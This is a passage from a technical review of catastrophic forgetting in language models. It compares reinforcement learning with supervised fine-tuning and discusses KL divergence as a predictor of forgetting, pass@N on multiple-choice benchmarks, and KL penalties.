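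Format training can't be the whole explanation, because EntroPIC also learned from mathematics problems with checkable final answers, yet its coding score rose. A score of zero can also come from readable programs. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics together with 5,000 coding problems. One of their test problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Before training, the model solved it in 375 of 1,024 tries, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training, it failed all 1,024 tries because every program ran out of time. The model could still write programs but no longer chose a fast enough method. It is hard to see how this could happen on nearly all of LiveCodeBench, though.

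A lower score can reflect at least three kinds of loss. The model may have the right answer but write it in an unreadable form. It may still have an ability but answer with a method that doesn't use it. Or the knowledge may be gone, so that no prompt will bring it out.

### Tests that separate format loss from knowledge loss

Four tests would help to tell these explanations apart for the Nemotron models or any others.

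| Test | If the output is at fault | If the knowledge is gone | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the saved outputs with a second extractor and read a sample | The score recovers | The score stays low | It can't find an answer that the model never gave |
| Use new prompts, with solved examples or the opening words of the answer | The score recovers | The score stays low | A failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt |
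| Compare the probabilities that the model gives to each option | The right option still ranks first as often as before | The right option ranks first less often, approaching chance | Some questions need written reasoning first |
| Retrain briefly on well-formed answers about other topics | The score recovers within a few steps | The score recovers slowly or not at all | Retraining can teach new skills as well as restore old ones |

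Researchers should run the tests in this order, because rescoring takes almost no compute and retraining takes the most. They should also run each test on the starting checkpoint, because a new prompt that raises QuestA's GPQA score by ten points is evidence of hidden ability only if it raises the starting checkpoint's score by less.

The probability test can underestimate reasoning models. Nemotron normally works through a question at length before choosing an option, so its first guess may be poor even when its final answer would be right. It can still be compared with its starting checkpoint on the same test. The equivalent test for coding measures how much probability each model assigns to a known correct program. If QuestA assigns such programs nearly as much probability as before, it has probably kept most of what it knew about code.

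The examples used in the retraining test must not teach the material in the benchmark. For instance, a few hundred boxed answers to history questions could restore a model's habit of naming an option without teaching it organic chemistry. A useful control is to give the same examples to a similar model that never had the ability. If both models improve equally fast, the speed of recovery is little evidence of what the first model retained.

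*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a little retraining can change a score. The starting checkpoint, Qwen3-4B, scored only 13% on MATH-500, largely because it didn't follow the required answer format. SFT on 1,000 examples of a different mathematical task raised the score to 55%. On GSM8K, where the model already used the required format, the same training changed the score from 83% to 82%. A researcher who saw only the 13% score could easily have concluded that the model could hardly do mathematics.

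### Evidence that some forgetting is recoverable

Before reinforcement learning on mathematics became common, researchers had found signs that lost abilities could be recovered. In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt. They recovered some abilities that had seemed lost by translating prompts into other languages, so that the prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data.

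According to Hou and colleagues' summary, Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that part of the measured decline after fine-tuning is what they called "spurious forgetting", in which the model keeps the underlying knowledge but stops responding in the way a task requires. Freezing the model's bottom layers, which process the input first, largely prevented it. Spurious forgetting accounts for only part of the decline, so other losses may not be recoverable.

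Some losses can't be caused by answer format. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from a standard dataset, with some digits far more common than others. They then used GRPO to train it mainly on the rare digits, and its error on the common ones rose steadily. The network always outputs one of the available digits, so unreadable answers can't explain the result, but a little retraining might still have restored the old performance. The network was also much smaller and simpler than a language model.

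### A failure that its authors distinguish from forgetting

Zouak and colleagues also report on a language model that gave clear but wrong answers. They created false statements by removing one condition from each of thousands of undergraduate mathematics theorems. They trained Qwen3-4B to write counterexamples, which satisfy the remaining conditions but break the conclusion. Each statement had its own program to check the model's answer. Training began with SFT on the 1,000 examples mentioned above, all of them counterexamples, and continued with GRPO on about 3,500 false statements.

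The starting checkpoint recognised 27% of 347 true theorems as true when the prompt had the same style as the training prompts. After SFT, the figure was 0% in all four training runs. When asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the SFT model called 70% of them false. The same training caused the same drop in Gemma-3-4B.

How much of the damage reinforcement learning repaired depended on the reward. The model recognised 66% of the true theorems when it was rewarded only for breaking the conclusion, but 33% when it also got partial credit for satisfying the conditions. The two versions were about equally good at finding counterexamples. Under partial credit, a failed attempt could still score up to 0.35, while declining to give a counterexample was penalised by 0.20, so the model learned to attempt one every time. Under the simpler reward, a failed attempt and a refusal both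 scored zero, so the model could learn to refuse when it was unsure.

Zouak and colleagues give four reasons why this isn't generic catastrophic forgetting:

1. The loss was selective, because the SFT model's mathematics score on MATH-500 rose while its recognition of true theorems vanished.
2. Reinforcement learning raised recognition far above its original level, which wouldn't happen if it had only restored an old behaviour.
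3. The reinforcement learning data contained no true theorems, so the model couldn't have relearned the skill from examples.
4. Two rewards produced very different results from the same SFT model, which general forgetting doesn't explain.

The third reason is the most convincing, because a model that had lost the ability to tell true theorems from false ones would have had little chance of relearning it from false statements alone. The model also probably didn't just learn to refuse more often. In the run that Zouak and colleagues analyse in detail, the version with the simpler reward recognised 65% of the true theorems but refused to give a counterexample for only 10% of the false statements.

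The first two reasons are weaker. Much of the MATH-500 gain came from better formatting, as Zouak and colleagues acknowledge, although the flat GSM8K score suggests that the SFT model kept its general mathematical ability. The original recognition score was also probably too low a baseline. When asked directly, the starting checkpoint ran out of tokens before giving a verdict on 62% of the theorems and called only 2.6% false, so about 93% of the verdicts it gave were right. After reinforcement learning, the model may have exceeded its original score mainly because it finished more of its answers.

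The drop from 27% to 0% is forgetting if the term means any fall in performance on an earlier task. But the evidence is against the narrower claim that SFT erased what the model knew about which theorems are true. Zouak and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, so training all of a model's parameters might do more lasting damage.

### Why pass@1024 measures variety on multiple-choice questions

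Pass@N doesn't work as a test for hidden knowledge on GPQA, because it gives a model many chances to guess each answer, which inflates the score. The table compares Cheng and colleagues' GPQA-Diamond results for Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after mathematics training, with the scores expected from guessing at random among the four options.

| Tries per question | Random guessing (%) | Qwen before training (%) | Qwen after training (%) |
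|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| 16 | 99.0 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
| 64 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| 256 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 95.8 |
| 1,024 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

With one try, the trained model does best and the random program worst. From 16 tries onwards, the trained model does worst, and the random program, which uses no knowledge, beats or ties with the untrained model. A model gets a high pass@N on this test by varying its choices, even if it chooses at random.

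The fall from 100% to 97.5% amounts to five of the 198 questions. A model fails a question only if it misses the right option 1,024 times in a row. A model that picked the right option just once in a hundred tries would still have a more than 99.99% chance of passing. The trained model therefore almost never chose the right answer on those five questions, though before training it had done so at least occasionally, perhaps by luck. After the same training, Gemma-3-12B-IT rose from 97.0% to 97.5%, a difference of one question.

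Cheng and colleagues also found that training reduced variety. They had a language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy. With up to 16 answers to each question, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after mathematics training. Yang and colleagues made the 8B model's answers more varied by raising the entropy target from 0.1 to 0.3. This increased pass@N on mathematics from 72.5% to 75.5% but lowered average accuracy from 57.4% to 56.0%.

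Nguyen and colleagues call pass@N the main measure of a model's reasoning capacity. This is more reasonable for questions without answer options, but guessing can still matter when N is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. After mathematics training, Qwen solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, down from 27. Before training, it had solved one of the two lost problems only three times in 1,024 tries and the other only once, so those successes may have been lucky.

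Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming. On CodeContests, Qwen solved 238 of 377 problems at least once before mathematics training and 240 afterwards. This is good evidence that the training left most of its coding ability intact. The same test on QuestA and JustRL would show whether they can still program, as long as the extractor can find the programs in their answers.

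## Why does reinforcement learning usually forget less than imitation?

The leading explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does, and so does less damage to its other abilities. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas imitation can train it to produce solutions it would rarely have written. Several experiments support this explanation. But better training settings remove much of imitation's disadvantage, and reinforcement learning can still make a model worse at tasks that call for a different approach.

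### Forgetting and distance from the starting checkpoint

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to outside programs. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some versions with SFT and others with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. Two stronger models wrote the solutions for SFT, DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry.

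To compare the methods at equal performance, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best retention each method reached at each level of skill on the new task. For the language tasks, they measured retention on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged, even in the versions that had learned the most. SFT lowered them, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. The learning rates overlapped, from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning and from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT, so the result doesn't depend on a fiftyfold difference like the one in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

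Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of training method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the starting checkpoint and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. A developer can calculate this during training without testing any old abilities.

Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered the second question by naming a digit, and any digit of the same parity was correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The network was then trained further on the digits alone and tested on how much it had forgotten about clothing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the labels followed an arbitrary rule, such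 as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the correct parity.

The researchers fitted a curve relating forgetting to each measure of change, using about 500 runs per method. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the starting network's outputs | 0.96 |
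| KL, averaged over the trained network's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in parameters (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve, so two networks with the same KL had forgotten about the same amount. The fit was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That may be right, but without repeated measurements, such noise would be hard to distinguish from a second cause of forgetting.

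A good fit can't show that distance causes forgetting, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. They trained the small network by SFT on labels that were always correct and as close as possible to its original behavior, and it forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's balance of learning and forgetting. In these tests, the choice of training answers mattered more than the algorithm.

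### Why reinforcement learning favours nearby solutions

Suppose a model uses strategy A on a problem 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only A and B work. Many different trained models would solve the problem every time, but some are much further from the starting checkpoint than others.

| After training | A | B | C | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A and B in proportion | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.22 |
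| Use A and B equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Use only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Copy a teacher who uses only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |

The KL values are averages over the trained model's outputs. The value in the first row is 0.625 × ln(0.625/0.5) + 0.375 × ln(0.375/0.3) = 0.22, and the value in the last row is ln(1/0.3) = 1.20.

Reinforcement learning tends towards the first row because of how it collects its data. Out of 100 answers, the model writes about 50 with A, 30 with B and 20 with C. The reward removes the 20 failures, which leaves A and B in their original proportion. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered mixture is always the closest one to the starting checkpoint among all mixtures that never fail. For any mixture that never fails,

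D(new‖old) = D(new‖filtered) − ln(share of old answers that succeed)

The last term is fixed, at −ln(0.8) = 0.22 in the example, and the first term is zero only when the new mixture equals the filtered one. Each update moves the model from its current position towards its own filtered answers. Under certain conditions, the model ends at the closest successful solution it can represent. SFT moves the model towards the teacher's mixture, even if that is far away.

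Real training doesn't meet all those conditions. The proof requires each round to fit the filtered answers almost exactly, and it assumes a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Cheng and colleagues analyse training in very small steps and find that, without a KL penalty, a model collapses onto whichever successful strategy it used most at the start. In the example, the model would end up using only A, with a KL of 0.69, which is three times the minimum but well below the 1.20 from copying B. Imitation doesn't always move a model further than RL does, because SFT on a teacher who used only A would produce the same result.

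The theorem and the experiments also use different directions of KL. The theorem is about minimising KL averaged over the trained model's outputs, whereas the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was KL averaged over the starting checkpoint's outputs. The latter is infinite in every row of the table, because C never appears after training. If the trained model keeps a 1% chance of using each abandoned strategy, it is 0.43 for keeping A and B in proportion and 2.20 for copying B. Keeping A and B in proportion therefore gives the lower KL in both directions, and the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small network.

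### Does it matter who wrote the answers?

GRPO's advantage could come from where its training answers come from or from its use of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by training the chemistry model with four methods.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

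The 1–0 Reinforce method amounts to SFT on the current model's correct answers, and it retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers generated by other models, and it forgot about as much as SFT. Retention therefore depended on whether the model being trained had generated the answers. This is evidence against Lai and colleagues' 2025 suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because of how it weights answers, including wrong ones.

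In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with other tasks and models. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on IFEval-style instructions, MMLU questions, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, the models imitated correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the gain on the new task, followed by the average change on the other tests, in percentage points.

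| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +11.9 / +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

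REINFORCE learns from the model's own answers but doesn't calculate an advantage. It caused far less forgetting than SFT in every comparison, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage mainly affects how much a model learns. Some of the comparisons are weak because Llama learned very little about Countdown with REINFORCE. The fairest is Llama on IFEval, where it learned almost equally well with REINFORCE and GRPO, but its scores on the other tests fell by 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. The advantage may therefore also reduce forgetting a little.

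They also ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The balance of learning and forgetting was similar in both, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting without a penalty, so the penalty is unlikely to be the main reason reinforcement learning usually forgets less.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Training on a model's own answers protects its other abilities less well if an earlier version of the model wrote them. In a method called Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues had the starting checkpoint attempt each question five times before training, then trained it on the correct attempts for two passes. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tests after learning MMLU this way, compared with 28.9 after imitating the 70B model and 0.3 after GRPO.

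This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that forgetting depends on how far away the target is. The starting checkpoint's correct answers are roughly the filtered mixture in the worked example, which is the closest successful target. The model still ended up far from where it began, with a KL of 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Training can overshoot even a nearby target, because repeated training on a fixed set of answers can push their probability well beyond what success requires, and a high learning rate can move the model too far.

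Generating new answers at the start of each pass prevented most of the forgetting. With this method, the Qwen models matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task and forgot little or nothing compared with GRPO. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run forgot only slightly more than GRPO itself. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

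Chen and colleagues were puzzled at first that reinforcement learning usually forgets less than SFT, because textbook reasoning predicts the opposite. SFT minimises a form of KL divergence that penalises the model for missing any part of the target distribution, so the model should spread its probability widely. Reinforcement learning minimises a form that lets the model settle on one part and abandon the rest. To find out when this reasoning fails, they simulated training with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another the new task, and measured forgetting as lost overlap with the old curve.

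When the simulated model had only one curve, it had to move that curve away from the old knowledge to learn the new task. Reinforcement learning then lost more of the overlap with the old knowledge (0.70) than SFT did (0.64), as the textbook reasoning predicts. When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning moved the spare one to the new task and left the other almost unchanged. SFT covered the new task quickly by taking probability from the old curve, and lost 0.12 of the overlap. At a lower learning rate, SFT forgot less but failed to learn the task.

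The version with two curves is probably the better analogy, because language models can do many things at once. It also suggests a limit to reinforcement learning's advantage, since reinforcement learning began to forget as well when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further from the spare curve. If a model has nothing close to the required behaviour, learning it may disturb the model's other abilities.

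### When a nearby solution still causes forgetting

Reinforcement learning can also harm an ability without changing a model much, if it suppresses a strategy that another task needs. Cheng and colleagues describe this with a simplified mathematical model, in which a language model answers each prompt by choosing a reasoning strategy from a shared library and then using it to write an answer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raises the probability of strategies that solve mathematics problems, and the change spreads to other prompts that the language model represents similarly.

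For a single training question, the new probability of a strategy on some other prompt is proportional to

old probability × (its probability on the training question after training ÷ before)^c

Here c is the overlap between the two prompts in the model's internal representation. Suppose mathematics training cuts strategy C from 20% to 1% on a training question and raises A and B in proportion. On a science question with the same starting preferences, C stays at 20% if the overlap is zero and falls to 4.8% if it is 0.5. With several training questions, their factors multiply, so even small overlaps can have a large effect. Ten such questions, each with an overlap of 0.3, would reduce C's probability to about one in 60,000.

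If training runs to completion with a vanishingly small KL penalty, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from the training questions, in their original proportions. The chance that it chooses a working strategy on another task is then

(old probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid) / (old probability of all favoured strategies)

SFT reinforces only the strategies in the teacher's solutions, even when others would have worked. The table continues the earlier example, with a teacher who uses only B on the mathematics problems. It assumes that the full effect of training carries over to each new task.

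| Strategies that solve the other task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After copying the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Only C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning finds the closest successful solution to the mathematics problems, but the model still does badly on tasks that need C, because C never helped with mathematics. Copying the teacher produces larger gains and larger losses. This fits the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, where SFT produced the best GPQA-Diamond score and the worst losses. It also fits Gemma's larger losses, if the Qwen teacher's strategies differed more from Gemma's own.

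Cheng and colleagues' direct evidence is the drop described earlier, from 3.24 strategies per question to 2.66 after mathematics training (95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.38 to 0.78). The average fell on all six benchmarks, with the largest drops on the two programming benchmarks. In one programming question, the task is to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. The starting checkpoint wrote 16 programs using three strategies, and eight of those programs used an efficient search through sorted numbers. After training, all 16 programs used that search.

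A fall in variety isn't the same as forgetting, though. Qwen's average accuracy rose on all six of those benchmarks, so the counts don't show that losing a strategy lowered a score. Counting strategies on ToolUse or IFEval, where Qwen's scores fell, would be a stronger test. The researchers also didn't measure the overlaps between prompts in the trained models, so the theory can explain gains and losses after the fact but can't yet predict which benchmark will decline.

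About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting checkpoint's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because one with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time. Making rare strategies more common can also help. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the starting checkpoint rarely solves, the share of problems Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51% after mathematics training.

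### How much of the difference is due to tuning?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that SFT's reputation for forgetting comes largely from poor settings. They repeated some of the experiments in *Retaining by Doing* with the original data and tests, then ran SFT again with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. A batch is the set of examples the model learns from in one update. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average change on five other tests, both in percentage points and averaged over three runs.

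| Model and new task | SFT, original style | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Retuning removed at least four-fifths of the gap in retention between SFT and GRPO in every row. In the first row, Joshi and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 and the batch size from 128 to 16. With these settings, SFT gained 0.55 points in retention instead of losing 33.0, and it also learned more MMLU.

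Chen and colleagues may have had less success with a low learning rate because their batches were larger. When they lowered the rate for Self-SFT, the model forgot less but couldn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Smaller batches give a model more updates, so it can learn the task in smaller steps. Two passes through 12,000 examples give about 190 updates in batches of 128, but 1,500 in batches of 16.

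GRPO still has some advantage in these results. It retained more in both 1B experiments and also learned more in the MMLU one. On the 8B model, it learned 3.2 points more on IFEval than retuned SFT, with similar retention. Joshi and colleagues retuned SFT for each experiment but didn't tune GRPO in the same way, so GRPO might also have improved with more tuning.

Poor tuning also can't easily explain the gap that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Their SFT runs already included a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, and they compared the best runs from each method. The two papers may disagree because of differences in model size, tasks or the teacher's solutions. Running both sets of tests on the same saved models would narrow down the cause.

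None of the retuned models was trained on mathematics. Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown, the task closest to mathematics, because the available SFT examples contained no reasoning. For SFT on mathematics, Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used a learning rate of 0.00005, the same as in the 8B runs here that forgot heavily. Some of the forgetting in their experiments might therefore be avoidable, but measuring how much would require repeating them at lower rates. Learning long reasoning solutions may also require larger changes to the model than learning short answers to MMLU questions.

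### Learning from demonstrations on-policy

Joshi and colleagues made a larger comparison between SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning, which learns from demonstrations on-policy. The model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, given the correct demonstration, predicts each next token of that answer. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's. This method has no reward, so it isn't reinforcement learning, but the comparison tests whether learning on-policy helps when both methods use the same demonstrations.

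Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on three new tasks, using either SFT or self-distillation. Settings were first chosen for the best sum of gain on the new task and retention elsewhere. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On tool use, the two methods were nearly equal. On American bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. With losses limited to three points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3.

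On-policy learning therefore helped most on the task where SFT couldn't improve much without forgetting. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates, which matters to developers who can test only a few settings. At high learning rates, however, it also forgot badly. Joshi and colleagues estimate that self-distillation training costs about 1.9 times as much as SFT.

With both methods, most of the forgetting appeared on tests that require written answers. At the highest learning rate, scores on instruction-following, coding, mathematics and safety fell by about 20 to 49 points on average, while scores on tests with fixed options, including MMLU, fell by only 3 to 8. The models may have kept much of their knowledge but lost the ability to write a usable answer. The two groups of tests also cover different subjects, which could also explain the difference. Testing the same coding or mathematics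 questions in multiple-choice form would help to separate these explanations.

The benefit of a low learning rate is consistent with the KL account, since smaller updates may leave the model closer to its starting checkpoint. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that doesn't require testing old abilities, but neither the change in parameters nor the loss on the new task worked. They don't report KL on the new task's prompts, which can also be measured without those tests. Calculating it for their saved models would be a good test of the KL account.

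### How well does KL predict forgetting?

Chen and colleagues measured KL in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues and found a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting, over 18 combinations of model, method and task. A linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. But the 0.52 pools tasks with very different KL ranges. KL ran into the hundreds on Countdown, where the model writes out its reasoning, and stayed below 50 on MMLU. Calculated separately for each task from their published numbers, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

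Each of those correlations rests on only six results, and much of their strength comes from GRPO having both low KL and little forgetting. KL is less useful for ranking the SFT methods. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B had a lower KL after Self-SFT than after imitating the 70B model (39.3 versus 48.4) but forgot more. Different models can also forget very different amounts at similar KLs. After learning MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 under Self-SFT, while Llama-3.2-1B lost only 0.3 with a KL of 4.1 under GRPO.

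Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, propose studying the model's internal components instead. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and examined its attention heads, which pass information between tokens. To find the heads that mattered for a question, they replaced the activity of some heads with the same heads' activity on an altered question. They looked for the set of heads whose replacement changed the answer, which they call a circuit. Before this training, the circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads.

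After reinforcement learning, the circuit kept about 68% of its original heads, compared with 52% after SFT. In the runs that learned the most, the figures were 72.5% and 59.0%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also retained more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the starting checkpoint was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that KL divergence may not reliably predict forgetting and that preserved circuits may explain it better.

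This challenges Shenfeld and colleagues less than it seems to, because their claim concerns KL on the new task, while the circuit study defines KL on tests of old abilities. The circuit study also gives no KL values, so readers can't judge the size of the difference. Its reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model, as in Zhou and colleagues' unlearning study, so it may have repaired some of the damage that SFT had done.

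Some overlap between circuits would also occur by chance. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads, or 46% of all the heads in the model. A random set of that size would contain about 46% of the original circuit, so SFT's overlap of 52% is only slightly above chance. The reinforcement learning model's overlap was 68%, well above the 51% expected by chance. SFT's low overlap could mean that it reorganised the circuit almost completely, or that the search finds somewhat different heads each time. Running the search twice on the starting checkpoint would show how repeatable it is.

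Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar difference with another internal measure. They compared how the starting checkpoint and the trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means the pattern of similarities between paragraphs is unchanged. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, at similar accuracy on the new task. Both studies suggest that SFT changes more inside the model than reinforcement learning does, but neither shows that these changes cause the forgetting.

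### Is on-policy training enough?

Experiments with robots suggest that on-policy training is only part of the explanation. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to teach large pretrained robot-control models a sequence of tasks, such as picking up and moving different objects. They trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and did nothing else to prevent forgetting.

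The models forgot very little on three sets of tasks. Average success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points on two sets and rose by 2.4 on the third. Success on tasks the models had never practised rose by 3.3 to 5.8 points. Methods designed to prevent forgetting often did worse overall than plain training because they made new tasks harder to learn. On the first set, the average gain was 9.3 points with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to important parameters, and 24.3 points with plain training.

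Hu and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to combining a large pretrained model, LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning. They report that removing any one of the three significantly increased forgetting, so on-policy learning helped but wasn't sufficient on its own. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' digit experiment, in which a small network without large-scale pretraining forgot the common digits under GRPO. Training only added parameters isn't sufficient either, since Zouak and colleagues trained their model that way and it stopped recognising true theorems after SFT.

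These robot results are only indirect evidence about language models trained on mathematics. The robot's tasks all used the same kinds of camera images, instructions and arm movements, so practice on one could easily help with another. Mathematics training does not reward anything like a safety refusal or a correctly formatted tool call, and a model can still lose those behaviors even when it learns on-policy.

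## Can a penalty for drifting from the original model prevent forgetting?

A KL penalty can reduce forgetting, but no version that researchers have tested prevents it reliably. The usual version measures drift only on the new training prompts, so it can miss changes on other tasks. Strengthening it also slows learning. Penalties that measure drift on an old task protect that task better, but they require prompts from that task.

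### What the coefficient trades off

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the standard objective as

average reward − β × D(trained model‖reference model)

Training maximizes this quantity. The reference model is usually the starting checkpoint, and the coefficient β controls how strongly the penalty discourages drift. When β is small, the model can move far from the reference for a little extra reward. Raising β keeps the model closer to the reference but also makes it learn less.

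To estimate the divergence, GRPO takes each token that the model writes during training, divides the reference model's probability for it by the trained model's, and computes

ratio − ln(ratio) − 1

In the earlier example, the starting checkpoint opens 50% of its answers with a derivation, and the trained model opens 90% of its answers that way. A derivation then contributes 0.14 (a ratio of 0.5/0.9), and any other opening contributes 2.39 (a ratio of 0.5/0.1). The trained model produces these openings 90% and 10% of the time, so the average contribution is 0.37, which matches the KL divergence calculated earlier.

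With a penalty, even ideal training doesn't reach a perfect score. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for the best result on a single prompt. With the direction of KL that GRPO uses, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). The table shows the accuracy a model would reach on a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time.

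| β | Success, KL averaged over the trained model's outputs (%) | Success, KL averaged over the reference model's outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6 | 21.7 |
| 1 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| 0.3 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| 0.1 | above 99.9 | 92.2 |

These values of β don't carry over directly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards and averages the divergence over tokens, but the trade-off is the same. At any strength, the penalty also keeps correct answers in their original proportions in the ideal solution, so a model that could solve a problem in two ways still uses both. Without a penalty, it would end up using only one, as Cheng and colleagues showed in their simplified model.

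### What a penalty on mathematics prompts misses

Both parts of the objective are averages over the training prompts. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, the penalty can stay near zero while the model's answers to science questions change completely.

Suppose a model already gives a boxed number as its answer to 99% of mathematics prompts, and training raises this to 99.5%. The KL divergence on those prompts is 0.0015. Suppose the model also starts boxing numbers on multiple-choice science questions, so the share of answers that name an option falls from 90% to 30%. The KL divergence there is 1.03, nearly 700 times as large. With DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, the mathematics prompts add a penalty of 0.00006. The science prompts would have added 0.04, but the penalty misses this change because the training data contains no science prompts.

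Drift isn't always larger on unrelated prompts. Huan and colleagues' model, for example, drifted less on IFEval prompts than on mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting fairly well, but this doesn't necessarily mean that penalising it would prevent forgetting.

### Forgetting across five tasks

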